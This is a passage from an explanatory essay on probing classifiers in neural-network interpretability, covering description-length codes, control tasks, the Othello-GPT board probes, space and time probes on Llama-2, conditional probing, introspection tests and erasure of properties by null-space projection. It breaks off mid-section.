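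Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A label to which a shared model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits to send, so good predictions make for a short message. The "online code" works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a random seed and a training procedure, and they divide the data into blocks.
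2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a model. If there are K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits.
3. Alice and Bob separately train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses this probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
5. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, probe trained on earlier blocks)

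where the sum runs over all labels after the first block. Alice never sends the probe's weights, because Bob can train the probe himself. She pays for the predictions it gets wrong while it is still learning.

For example, suppose 1,000 binary labels are encoded in blocks that end at labels 100, 500 and 1,000. The first 100 labels take 100 bits. If the labels are easy to decode from the activations, a probe trained on those 100 examples might give each correct label a probability of 0.9, so each remaining label takes 0.152 bits. The other 900 labels then take 137 bits, for a total of 237. If the labels are hard to decode, the probe might do no better than chance after 100 examples and reach 0.9 only after 500. The total is then 100 + 400 + 76 = 576 bits. The total is higher in the second case because the probe needed more examples to become equally good.

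Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using about 950,000 words and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. They compared the real tags with a control task, in which each vocabulary word had one random tag across all sentences. A probe can learn the random tags only by memorising each word's tag.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
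|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The random tags depend only on the word, while the real tags also depend on context, so the probe was more accurate on the random tags. By accuracy alone, layer 0 seems to encode arbitrary labels better than grammar. But the online code used almost twice as many bits for the random tags, which suggests the opposite. When the researchers repeated the comparison with ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter description length for all ten.

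They tried a second code, which counts the probe's weights directly in the code length and removes neurons that add more to that length than they save. At layer 0, the probe for real tags kept 33 and 49 neurons in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random tags kept 214 and 137.

Untrained networks gave a similar result. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones, a probe on layer 1 still identified 95.7 per cent of real tags, against 97.8 per cent with the trained weights. The code length was 294 kilobits with the random weights and 192 kilobits with the trained ones.

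Description length seems better than accuracy for comparing two sets of activations, or two sets of labels, on the same data. But it isn't an absolute measure, because it depends on the probe, how the probe is trained and the size of the dataset. With more data, the probe's early mistakes make up a smaller share of the total, and the average number of bits per label should approach the V-entropy. If a pattern is hard to learn from a thousand examples, its labels may still take few bits each to encode in a dataset of a million.

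### Why linear probes are the usual choice

A larger family V can only lower the V-entropy. At one extreme, V contains every function, and every layer of an injective network has all the information about its input again. At the other, V contains only predictors that ignore h, and nothing has any usable information. All the interesting answers lie in between, so someone has to defend a particular V. (Researchers who test for causal abstraction face the same choice when they decide how complicated an alignment map may be.)

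One reason to choose linear probes is that they need less data to train than more complex probes. A better reason is that a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so a single neuron could detect a quantity that a linear probe can find. Linear readouts also help researchers trace where a quantity came from. In a transformer, the activation at each layer is the sum of what earlier components have added, so a linear readout splits into one contribution from each component.

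Baker and colleagues point out that the linear standard may be too strict for brains, because single neurons can perform non-linear operations. It may be too strict for transformers as well, because most transformer layers contain a small network with a hidden layer, which can compute XOR. If a and b are both easy to read, the next layer could combine them in one step, so a linear probe underestimates what the model can use. The standard may also be too lax for brains. A linear probe can draw on every neuron in a region at once, but connections between neurons are sparse, so it may be that no real downstream neuron can do the same.

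Whether a representation counts as linear depends on which quantity the probe is trained to predict. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. Their concern was practical, because other researchers had recently described a representation as non-linear after testing it with the wrong labels.

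### The Othello board

Othello is a game for two players on an 8 × 8 board. A player must place a disc so that at least one of the opponent's discs lies in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "F5 D6 C3". The network was given neither the board nor the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

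They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time in the network's best layer, against about 25 per cent for the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a way that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

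*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes an objection to non-linear probes. The activations reveal the list of moves, so a probe that had learned the rules could compute the board from the moves instead of reading it from the network. The result for the untrained network partly answers this objection, because the same kind of probe couldn't reconstruct the board from that network's activations, even though they also depend on the moves. But perhaps random weights just make the moves harder to decode.

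The interventions are a stronger reply, because a probe that merely computed the board for itself would be of little use for changing the network's moves. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output showed that one square had changed, then let the network continue. They compared the network's top N moves with the N moves that were legal on the altered board, counting both wrong inclusions and omissions. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 for its predictions without the intervention. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

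In 2023, Nanda and colleagues kept the same network but, instead of labelling each disc black or white, labelled it "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. This raised the share of squares that the best linear probe identified from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent, slightly more than the 98.7 per cent that the non-linear probe had identified with the black and white labels.

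Toy network A shows why the choice of labels matters. Black moves on odd turns, so a black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. Colour is therefore the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A linear probe could read both of these perfectly and still be unable to compute colour from them. In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are also natural labels for a network that predicts legal moves, since the rules are the same for both players.

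The linear directions made the interventions simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activation at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors per case, compared with 2.73.

From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer of the network than the complete board does. Yet interventions on the board representation worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors instead of 1.988. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, some of which need only part of the board.

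The case shows that when a linear probe fails, the problem may be the researcher's description of Z. But relabelling could also make the test too easy to pass. If someone tried thousands of definitions of Z until a linear probe succeeded, the search would add much of the same flexibility as a powerful probe. Here the relabelling used a single rule that follows from the symmetry of the game, and the interventions confirmed it.

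Later work has mostly upheld the relabelled board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) adds a qualification from smaller networks. A one-layer network plays legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe can read the board from it, but interventions showed that it doesn't use this information to choose its move, whereas a four-layer network does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the view that has since emerged, that the network first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for structure that separate linear probes miss, since squares and colours are distinct concepts.

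In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tests how much of the board can be predicted from a simple record of who placed each disc, ignoring all the flips. This record predicted black, white or empty with 80 per cent accuracy, better than the original linear probe's 74 per cent. For "mine" and "yours", the record reached 81 per cent and the linear probe 99 per cent, so the probe covered about 92 per cent of the gap between the record and a perfect score. Garg's result supports the claim that the network has computed the effects of the flips and made them linearly readable.

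### Why would linear directions form at all?

Linear probes would need no further defence if training always produced linear representations. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies when it does, using two concepts, shape and colour. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives one "shape" direction, and doing the same for blue circles and squares gives another. The paper defines α as the cosine of the angle between these directions. If α = 1, they are parallel, and a probe that has learned shape from red objects can use the same direction for blue ones.

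What pulls the two directions apart is, once again, XOR. Let ν be the strength of the part of the data that depends on the XOR of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. Then

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

For a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear steps, Yang and colleagues solve the equations of training exactly, under some symmetry assumptions. At the end of training,

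α = (1 − √(ν_in ν_out))/(1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

where ν_in describes the inputs and ν_out the outputs that the network has to learn. If ν_in = 1, the shape directions in the inputs are perpendicular. With ν_out = 1/16, training would bring them to α = (1 − ¼)/(1 + ¼) = 0.6. If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, ν_out = 0 and the directions become perfectly parallel. More layers help when the targets are better aligned than the inputs, and starting from small weights can keep α close to 1 for a long time, even if it eventually falls.

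The non-linear steps in real networks weaken the effect. Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, applying either of two common non-linearities never improves a positive α and generally lowers it. With one of them, ReLU, the final α can be poor even when the targets are perfect. They also tested 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, in Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Removing one non-linear step just before the measured activation made the translation directions more parallel for all 18 pairs, though linear probes improved by only about 1 percentage point on average.

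Under the theory, linear representations seem to be a common but not inevitable result of training. Whether they form depends on the data, the objective and the architecture. In next-word prediction the targets are noisy, so even the simple theory doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

Some quantities also need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sunday is next to Monday on the circle, but the two are as far apart as possible when the days are numbered from 1 (Monday) to 7 (Sunday), so no single direction can give the right number for every day. A linear probe with seven outputs can still identify each day, because each day is the farthest point on the circle in some direction. Whether the days count as "linearly represented" therefore depends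 on whether the probe has to give the day's number or only identify the day.

### Latitude, longitude and dates

For a quantity such as latitude, the usual score is R², the share of the variance that the probe explains:

R² = 1 − (average squared error)/(variance of Z)

Xu and colleagues show that this is a form of usable information. Let V contain predictors that describe Z by a bell curve with a variance of ½, centred on a linear function of h. The log-loss, in natural logarithms, is then the squared error plus a constant. Without h, the best guess is the average of Z, and the squared error is the variance of Z. With h, it is whatever error the best linear fit leaves. The constant cancels, so

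I_V(h → Z) = variance of Z − average squared error = R² × variance of Z

This is finite even when the mutual information is infinite, and dividing by the variance gives a score that doesn't depend on the units.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used this score in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran tens of thousands of headlines and names of places, people and artworks through Llama-2, a family of language models. They then fitted linear probes to predict the coordinates or date of each from the activation at its last token. The table shows R² on held-out examples for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

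| Quantity | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The non-linear probes were hardly better than the linear ones, and sometimes worse. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that both are linearly decodable.

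But they also pointed out that a linear probe can supply a lot of the geography itself. Suppose the model has one feature for each country and does not represent latitude. A probe could multiply the "France" feature by the latitude of central France, do the same for every other country, and add up the results. It would assign every French town the latitude of central France, which is accurate enough to give a high R² on a world map.

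To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country out of the probes' training data and then used the probes to locate places in that country. For each place, the error was the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, which is much worse but still far better than chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others but not in the right place. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

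Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. The test can't rule out that the model instead has features for larger regions that cross borders. The evidence looks stronger to me for dates than for places.

*More than Correlation* (2023) reports similar linear maps from two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Garg's later analysis weakens the evidence from some of the original results, because place names reveal a lot about location. A predictor that saw only short sequences of letters in each name, and no activations, reached an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. The Llama-2 probes still closed 63 to 77 per cent of the gap between these scores and a perfect one, so the names alone don't explain those maps. In New York City, however, the letters gave 0.33 (95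 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37), while the probes scored 0.22 on the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 on the largest. Borough names and street numbers could explain those probe scores even if the models had no map of the city.

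## Is the probe reading the model or learning the task?

A probe is a trained model, so some of its success may come from what it learned in training rather than from what the network represents. For instance, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that their map probes had memorised the absolute positions of places.

A part-of-speech probe trained on thousands of labelled words can learn that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is usually a noun. The network then only has to supply the word's identity, which was already in the input. Even a linear probe can memorise labels. Suppose each word has one fixed vector, and no word's vector is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any assignment of labels to words, however arbitrary, some linear probe labels every word correctly. The vectors can meet this condition only if there are no more words than dimensions, but a probe with a hidden layer can memorise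 more words.

### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, it works as follows:

1. List the distinct words in the corpus, and draw one of the 45 tags at random for each, with common tags coming up more often. "Love" might become a preposition.
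2. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train one probe on the real tags and another of the same design on the random tags, using the same activations.
4. Test both on new sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

The second probe can only guess at words that were not in its training data.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the control, they gave each distinct word one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The table shows percentage accuracy on the first layer of ELMo that uses context.

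| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real dependencies | Random dependencies | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for dependencies) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

For tagging, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity helped almost entirely with memorising. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs and neurons, did not help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 did help. Accuracy stayed at 97.2 per cent on the real tags but fell to 80.6 per cent on the random ones.

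The result is less clear for dependencies, because the probe's hidden layers improved accuracy on the real task by 3 to 5 points. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might reasonably choose a less selective probe for this task, since a bilinear probe seems to miss some of the information.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The next table gives the linear probe's results on two layers of ELMo and on an untrained network that receives ELMo's word vectors.

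| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate than probes on layer 2, which barely beat probes on an untrained network, but layer 2 has much higher selectivity than both. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1 because it is closer to the input, so a probe there can rely more on a memorised list. This is plausible, but it also means that layer 2 could be more selective just because words are harder to identify from it, even if it holds no more grammar.

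### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task gives each word only one label, so "love" can never be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The ideal solver is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. A researcher who maximises selectivity will therefore choose probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also have to memorise words to know a language.

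The control task's lack of ambiguity seems to me a point in its favour. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a lookup table would get most of the real tags right too. The control has to resemble that shortcut, and its resemblance to natural language matters little.

A more serious limitation is that selectivity measures what a probe could memorise, not what it did memorise on the real task. Hewitt and Liang looked at the probes' errors for evidence that this capacity affected the real task. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe was more often right. They suspect that the larger probe was combining separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe was more accurate overall, so it should mislead researchers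 less often.

### Does the control task measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. If so, accuracy on the task's random tags should not depend on which activations the probe receives. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) checked this with GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They tested two ordinary probes and a learned prompt, which is a series of 200 trained vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

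| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Learned prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Accuracy on the random tags fell for every method when the researchers replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Selectivity and the untrained-model test also give conflicting results for the prompt. The prompt has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, which suggests that it memorises the most. But on the untrained model it does little better than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself.

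Selectivity can therefore be low because the probe is powerful or because the activations make words easy to identify. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) describe an example of the second case in two Pythia models. Selectivity for two properties of a word's place in the sentence's grammatical tree rose steadily but stayed negative at all 19 points in training that they tested. They explain that a linear probe can easily read a word's identity, while these properties depend more on context.

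The opposite problem arose when the quantity was a statistic of word sequences, such as how often one word follows another. No sequence appeared in both the training and the test data, so the control probe had nothing useful to memorise and scored below zero. Subtracting this negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

### The argument from error terms

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between reading the model and learning the task. They start from the same formula for a probe's cross-entropy as Pimentel and colleagues, with H(Z|h) written as H(Z) − I(Z;h):

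cross-entropy = H(Z) − I(Z;h) + KL

A probe can have a low cross-entropy because the activations carry a lot of information about Z or because the probe has learned to match the true probabilities closely. Zhu and Rudzicz identify the first with reading the model and the second with learning the task.

They then compare control tasks with the control functions that Pimentel and colleagues use, which change the activations and keep the labels. If selectivity is measured in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, then

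control cross-entropy − real cross-entropy = I(Z;h) − (KL_real − KL_control + constant)

The term in brackets is the error in using this difference to estimate I(Z;h). The error in estimating the gain from a control function is also KL_real minus KL_control, but KL_control now comes from the probe on the altered activations. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two methods are nearly equivalent.

Their experiments support this only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and the gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this strong agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same method correlated about as weakly with each other. But with correlations this low, the two methods will often favour different probes.

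The derivation also assumes that the control labels are independent of h. That is true before anyone draws the random tags. Once they are drawn, the word determines the tag, and h usually determines the word. A probe could not reach 92.8 per cent on labels that were independent of its input. If h does identify the word, then H(C|h) = 0, where C is the control label, and the control cross-entropy is simply KL_control. The difference becomes

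control cross-entropy − real cross-entropy = KL_control − KL_real − H(Z|h)

In an injective network, H(Z|h) is the same at every layer that takes in the context. Any difference in this version of selectivity between two such layers therefore comes entirely from how closely the probes approach the true probabilities. So this selectivity measures how easy Z is to extract compared with an arbitrary label for each word.

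### Choosing a control that fits the shortcut

Giving words random tags is useful when a probe might simply memorize a list of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a different shortcut, an activation's position in the model's written reasoning. Its probes predict which activations from that reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control assigns each position a random label, which all activations at that position share. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. To beat the second control, a probe must distinguish successes from failures at the same position.

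Shuffling the labels of individual examples, without regard to words or positions, is a much weaker check. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a task with three classes, and accuracy fell to about 33 per cent on each of 13 models. We should expect this however powerful the probe is, because memorising shuffled training labels doesn't help with new examples.

A well-matched control can still prevent mistakes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe for the colour of an object had the right answer among its top ten guesses at least 82 per cent of the time on all six models. The control probe did as well or better on every model. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could score well just by listing common colours.

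Some properties have no obvious control task. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) used random tags as a control for parts of speech, but they couldn't see how to extend the method to the topic of a news article, which belongs to the whole text, or to names that span several words. For those two tasks, they compared the trained models with untrained networks.

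### Untrained networks and input-only probes

These comparisons keep the real labels and change what the probe receives.

| Baseline | What the probe receives | What a better score with h rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Activations from an untrained network | The input and the architecture are enough to explain the score |
| Input only | Word vectors, letters or another simple description of the input | This description is enough to explain the score |
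| Conditional | The simple description, with and without h | h adds nothing that the probe can use |

Random weights are a more demanding baseline than random guessing, because an untrained network can pass on a lot of information. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a test in which probes had to identify which of nine places in a model a signal had been injected into. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the probe was right 18 per cent of the time before the model had any training, and 77 per cent after the model was trained on 8.4 billion tokens.

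When a random network is used as a baseline, it matters which weights are random. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and left the rest of the network untrained, and a linear probe still identified 96.3 per cent of tags. With every weight in GPT-2 random, a linear probe identified only 38.8 per cent. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but a linear probe may be unable to recover even the identity of the words from a fully random network, which would make it an easy baseline to beat.

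*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the stricter baseline. It keeps the word vectors of Pythia-160m and randomises the later layers 100 times. When probes predicted the locations of places, the trained model's final layers beat this baseline by about 25 standard deviations. The improvement was statistically clear but small, and much of the location information was already in the word vectors.

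Input-only probes test this directly. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis using the average of the fixed vectors of the words in each name. These vectors reflect which words tend to occur near each other, and no network processes the name. Probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death of historical figures. Probes on Llama-2 did considerably better, but most of the improvement came from placing locations in the right country and people in the right century. Probes on fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which differ even when people or places share a name, matched those on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 for year of death.

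This weakens the claim that the model must have computed a map or a timeline from the name. It doesn't show that the model lacks one, since word vectors and activations could both contain the same property.

Another model's activations can serve as a fuller description of the input. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted a type of derailed response with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced these responses, apparently because the prompts that led to them were more ambiguous than the others. Part of the remaining gap may also exist because the larger model represents the prompt in more detail.

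### What h adds to the baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide information that the activations contain. For example, activations might encode the part of speech only for ambiguous words like "love". A probe on these activations would score lower than a baseline that looks up each word's usual part of speech in a list, so the difference would be negative even though the activations contain exactly the information the list lacks.

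Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe both. If B is the baseline, one probe receives B together with h, and the other receives B with zeros in place of h. The difference between their scores estimates conditional V-information:

I_V(h → Z | B) = H_V(Z|B) − H_V(Z|B, h)

Subtracting the score for B from the score for h can miss information that h provides only in combination with B. Suppose B and h are independent fair bits and Z = B XOR h. Neither bit predicts Z alone, so both scores are 0 bits and their difference is 0. But a probe that can multiply its inputs can compute Z exactly from B and h together, so the conditional information is 1 bit.

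The method is also relevant to the reversal between ELMo's layers. The table shows usable information in bits, with the word vectors of layer 0 as the baseline.

| Property | Layer 1, subtracting | Layer 2, subtracting | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Layer 1 still leads on part of speech, but by 0.02 bits instead of 0.04. Much of the information that layer 2 seemed to have lost was already in the word vectors. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity was distorting the comparison, but not the idea that layer 2 has more grammatical information than layer 1. In RoBERTa, a transformer, part-of-speech information beyond what the word vectors contain also lasts into deeper layers than it appeared to with subtraction.

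The result of conditional probing still depends on the choice of B. If B is a list of word identities, we may credit h with information that a count of neighbouring words would also have provided.

### Can a model read its own activations?

Recent work on introspection faces the same problem, with the language model in place of the probe. In a 2025 experiment, Ji-An and colleagues computed a score from a model's activations on each of several hundred short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They divided the scores into two groups, showed the model some descriptions with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it can monitor its own activations.

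Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether the text alone was enough to predict groups defined by a model's activations. They trained linear probes on the model's uncontextualised embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before any layer has combined them. Given the same number of examples, these probes matched or beat the model when the groups were based on the main direction of variation in its activations. The study also defined groups using a probe trained to detect unethical actions. When the researchers shuffled the ethical labels before training that probe, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group. The resulting direction still existed in the activations, but it no longer matched anything obvious in the text.

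A second experiment used conflicts between what a model has learned and what a prompt claims, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Rome. Other researchers had measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer, sorted these measurements into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Llama-3-70B was right 46 per cent of the time for the true answer and 54 per cent for the false one. Probes given only the embeddings of two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", were right 50 and 57 per cent of the time. Gemma-3-27B was right 48 per cent of the time for the true answer and 42 per cent for the false one, compared with 57 and 50 per cent for the best probes.

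The second comparison is unequal because the probes trained on 450 examples while the models saw 30. It does show that the groups are about as predictable from the names as from whatever the models used, but it can't show that the models used the names. Singh and colleagues say a better-designed version of these tests might still demonstrate access to internal states.

An input-only probe can't explain every result of this kind. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey reported in 2025 that Claude models could sometimes tell when a researcher had added a concept directly to their activations, which leaves the input text unchanged. Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models, then added trials with prompts describing the model as obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections too. They still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when given a separate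 option for manipulated prompts. The models may be detecting that something is unusual, but not that someone has changed their activations.

### What high selectivity establishes

High selectivity is good evidence that a particular probe learns Z from h much more easily than it learns arbitrary labels for the same words. That makes memorisation a less likely explanation of the probe's success, and it helps researchers choose between probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong if encoding means more than being easy to extract.

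Selectivity and the baselines in this section give no evidence about what the network does with Z. They would all give the same results for toy networks B and C, although only C uses Z.

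## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

Toy networks B and C have the same activation, (a, Z), so no probe can tell them apart. An experimenter can do so by erasing Z, for instance by replacing it with its average, ½, on every input. B's output doesn't change, because B outputs a, but C outputs Z, so it now outputs ½ every time. A probe can easily read Z from B's activation, but nothing downstream depends on it. B therefore fails the criterion of use that Harding sets for representation in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*.

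### Properties the task doesn't need

Real networks also contain information they don't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For some of the networks, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help distinguish the answers. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed all of them for the tense of new sentences. In one design, the probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time on the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9 per cent of the time on the one trained on ordinary pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The results were similar when they probed for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

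Much of this information came from word vectors that other researchers had already trained. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 61 and 64 per cent, again whether or not tense could help with the task. In a separate artificial task, a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well when the network's activations were smaller.

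Those networks were small and none was a transformer. Probe accuracy might still be a rough guide to behaviour in larger models, if the models whose activations show grammar most clearly are also the best at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) ran the best current test of this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, comparing 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to reconstruct which words in a sentence depend on which. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

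Probe accuracy explained at most 5 per cent of the variation in the models' grammar scores, and none of the three relationships was statistically significant (p = 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998). Among 13 grammatical phenomena, only one, the agreement of words like "himself", had a significant relationship with any syntax probe. But a control probe for word similarity, which is unrelated to sentence structure, also predicted performance on one phenomenon, so a single correlation of this kind is weak evidence that a model uses the information a probe finds. In three of four difficult test sets, for most models, the probe's success at finding a specific link, such as the one between a subject and its verb, matched the model's success on the sentence only 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

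This is good evidence against using a probe's accuracy to predict how well a model will do. It is weaker evidence about whether models use the information a probe finds, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't intervene on any model. All the models might use the grammar in their activations and score differently for other reasons. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* also cites some contrary evidence, a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which models relied more on properties that were easier to extract, as measured by description length instead of accuracy.

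### How to erase a property

To test for use directly, researchers need a way to remove Z from an activation and leave everything else alone. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection, or INLP. For a property with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe, with weights w, to predict Z from the activations.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along w: h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] w. The probe now gives the same output for every input.
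3. Train a new probe on the edited activations, because other directions may also predict Z, and remove its direction too.
4. Continue until a new probe can do no better than always guessing the most common value.

One test trained classifiers to tell male-associated from female-associated words using their word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0 per cent.

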